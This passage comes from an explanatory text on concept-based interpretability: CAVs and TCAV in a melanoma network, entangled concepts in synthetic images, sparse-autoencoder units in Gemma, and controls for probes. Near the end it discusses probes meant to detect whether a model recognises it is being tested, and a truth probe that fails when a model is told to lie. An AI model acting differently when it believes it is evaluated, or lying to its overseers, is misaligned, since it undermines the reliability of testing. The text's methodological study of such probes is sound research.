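A CAV represents the difference between a set of examples and a set of counterexamples, so changing the counterexamples can change its meaning. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example from a network that recognises melanoma, a type of skin cancer. The paper tests the network for concepts that doctors use, such as regular and irregular vascular structures (patterns of blood vessels).

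With random skin images as counterexamples, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers then used images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature altogether, and accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. But the CAVs for "regular" and "irregular" were now more similar to each other than to those for the other concepts, even though they are opposites.

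Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the two concepts used the same counterexamples. Suppose the first activation number shows whether vessels are visible and the second shows how regular they are. Images without vessels average (0, 0), those with regular vessels (1, 0.5) and those with irregular vessels (1, −0.5). The directions from the first group to the other two then have a cosine of 0.6, because both mostly represent the presence of vessels. The direction from irregular to regular vessels is (0, 1), which represents only regularity.

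The TCAV scores did not reveal this problem. They were similar with either set of counterexamples and often consistent across layers, and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores. In this case, agreement with medical knowledge was not evidence that the CAVs represented the right concepts.

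### Entangled concepts

Sometimes the correlation is already in the network's training data, so a vector labelled with one concept also responds to another. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. To study it, they created Elements, a set of artificial images in which they control the shape, colour, texture and position of every object.

Networks were trained on three versions of a dataset. In the first, all combinations of shape, colour and texture were equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also have other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar from one version to the next, and in the third they were nearly identical.

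The researchers then tested the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers, but in the second network "red" did too. Colour isn't part of the class's definition, and the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably didn't use red and that the high score was misleading.

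The perfect accuracy shows only that the network doesn't need red. Every red object in that version is a triangle, so a network that used red as extra evidence for a triangle would never make a mistake because of it. Testing the network on red striped squares would settle whether it uses red. If it classified them as striped triangles, the score for "red" would have been right.

CAVs can also be entangled with the absence of other concepts. Each object in Elements has only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often pointed in partly opposite directions. A high score for "red" may therefore partly reflect the absence of blue.

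Position can become part of a concept in the same way. If all the striped objects in the examples are on the left, the CAV represents stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues used this as a test. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs made from objects on the left had high scores, while those made from objects on the right often didn't differ significantly from chance. In the skin images, the CAV for "dark borders" mainly reflected borders at the top. Randomly flipping the examples made the CAV more accurate, but most of its weight stayed on one side.

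### Which layer?

The layer can even determine whether a concept appears to raise or lower the output. In a network trained on Elements, Nicolson and colleagues found that the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer, so poor CAVs don't explain the contradiction. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, stripes had a clear positive effect on "tiger" and "leopard" in late layers but no clear effect in earlier ones.

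They measured how common such disagreements are with

consistency = |2 × (share of layers with a score above chance) − 1|

which is 1 if all layers agree on the sign and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for photographs. But 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements, and 14% of those in photographs, scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority.

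Some disagreement between layers is unavoidable because moving the activations in one layer usually has a different effect from moving them in another. Suppose the next layer applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to −3 changes nothing, so no single step in the next layer can reproduce both effects. Opposite scores in two layers can therefore both be accurate for their own layer's activations, but then neither supports a general claim that the model is sensitive to the concept.

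### How many concepts?

Including more concepts reduces the risk of leaving out an important one, but makes the explanation harder to use. Some methods use all 1,197 concepts in Broden. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark the concepts present in a photograph and then choose which of four scenes the network had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
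|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images, no concepts | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

When asked how many concepts they preferred in an explanation, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend at most 32. This limit is based mostly on preferences, since participants predicted the network's output about as well with 8 concepts as with 32 and weren't tested with more. They also had little experience with machine learning, and the researchers note that developers looking for errors may accept longer explanations.

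The analysis and the explanation don't need to use the same number of concepts. Researchers can include hundreds of concepts in a regression to avoid omitting a correlated one and then show people only the few with the largest effects.

### When a model's concepts don't match ours

A longer list doesn't help if the model groups its inputs in a way that none of the listed concepts describes. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) looked for such groups in seven language models, including BERT. They sorted the activations for words in news articles into 1,000 clusters per layer and compared each cluster with existing categories, such as parts of speech, suffixes and groups of words with related meanings. Between 27.6% and 56.4% of clusters, depending on the model, matched no category at the 90% threshold.

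Many of the unmatched clusters were still easy to understand. One combined place names with related adjectives, and another contained different forms of verbs with similar meanings. The researchers could describe most of the unmatched clusters by combining three categories. This is limited evidence that the clusters are easy to understand, because adding categories to a description can only increase the share of a cluster it covers.

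The results also depend on what counts as a human concept. XLM-R, a multilingual model, had the best match, but many clusters in the multilingual models matched mere sequences of letters. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to the way these models split words into small pieces. If letter sequences had not counted as concepts, the multilingual models would have had fewer matches.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, found a mismatch for a much simpler concept, the first letter of a token. They used sparse autoencoders to split activations into simpler units, each ideally standing for one recognisable thing. For each letter, they took the most selective unit among those active for at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. They repeated this with 36 autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B.

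Only 5% of these units closely matched their letter. The unit for "b" was also active for "getBean" and "listBox", and such units tended to respond to tokens whose second character was the letter. Zhang and colleagues say the units had learned roughly "the letter near the start".

A limited test could easily have missed this, because a rule describing the unit for "b" scored 0.93 out of 1 on tokens held out from the original data but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. But requiring a single unit to match the letter may be too strict, since the model could represent "starts with b" by a combination of units, none of which needs to match the letter on its own. The finding also concerns the autoencoder's units, and Gemma itself may represent first letters more precisely.

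### Controls and what they rule out

Each of the following controls can rule out a particular alternative meaning of a concept, but no control can show that the concept means exactly what its name suggests.

| Control | What it can rule out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples or directions | An arbitrary vector would do as well | A cue shared by all the concept's examples |
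| A classifier that uses only keywords | Those keywords are enough | Other features of the wording |
| Close rival concepts | The result belongs to one of the tested rivals | A rival that nobody tested |
| Several layers | The result is peculiar to one layer | Entanglement in every layer |
| Wordings held out from training | The probe learned particular phrases | A cue common to old and new wordings |

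For random controls, the spread matters as much as the average. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses shuffled labels and random directions as controls, and finds that the two differ more in spread than in average. Suppose the random controls average 0.50 and a concept scores 0.60. That score is strong evidence that the concept does better than chance if the controls have a standard deviation of 0.02, but it is unremarkable if their standard deviation is 0.10.

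The keyword classifier should use the same training and test data as the probe. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may still be detecting meaning, but the data can't show that it is. By contrast, the probes for the roles of variables in code did better than a classifier given only the text.

Testing rival concepts is especially important when two properties nearly always occur together. For example, researchers have trained probes to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested, but tests often have a distinctive format, such as multiple-choice questions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied the purpose and format of prompts independently in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and warns that such probes may detect the format instead of the purpose.

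*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids part of this problem by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair reads like a user's request and the other like a test, for instance by mentioning a benchmark. This makes format a less likely explanation, but the probe could still learn to recognise words like "benchmark". The paper evaluates the probe on four separate datasets, which helps to rule out that explanation. However, these datasets include both user conversations and maths problems, so format may again explain the results. A fairer test would present the same maths problem as homework and as a benchmark question, without reusing keywords from the training pairs.

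Testing several layers also makes a false positive more likely. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one is about 40%. Researchers should therefore correct for the number of layers or require a positive result in most of them.

A test on unseen wordings must hold out whole templates. If a random split puts "How to make a bomb" in the training set and "How to make a gun" in the test set, a probe can succeed by recognising "How to make a".

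### When a test finds no effect

A null result means that a particular test didn't detect a concept, and the model may still use it. In the example where a model answers "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present, both concepts are essential, but each has an average effect of zero. The model may also represent the concept in another layer or in a non-linear form. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses only linear probes and acknowledges that the model could represent awareness of a test in a way these probes can't detect.

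The CAV may also represent its concept too poorly for the test to be informative. Some of the classifiers for medical concepts in the melanoma study were barely better than guessing. If a CAV from one of these classifiers had no significant effect, the most likely reason would be that it didn't represent the concept.

Even a probe that does worse than chance doesn't show that the information is missing. Suppose researchers train a probe for truth only on cases in which the model answers truthfully. Then "this statement is true" and "the model will say this statement is true" have the same labels, so the probe may learn either one. If it learns the second and the researchers then instruct the model to lie, the probe will be wrong nearly every time, even though the model may still represent the truth elsewhere in its activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends training on both truthful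 and deceptive cases where labelled examples of deception exist.

A null result is more informative if the same procedure can detect a concept that a model is known to use. Researchers can check this by training a model on data like Elements, in which the correct answer depends on the concept. If the procedure misses the concept in that model too, its failure to find the concept in another model is only weak evidence that the other model doesn't use it.
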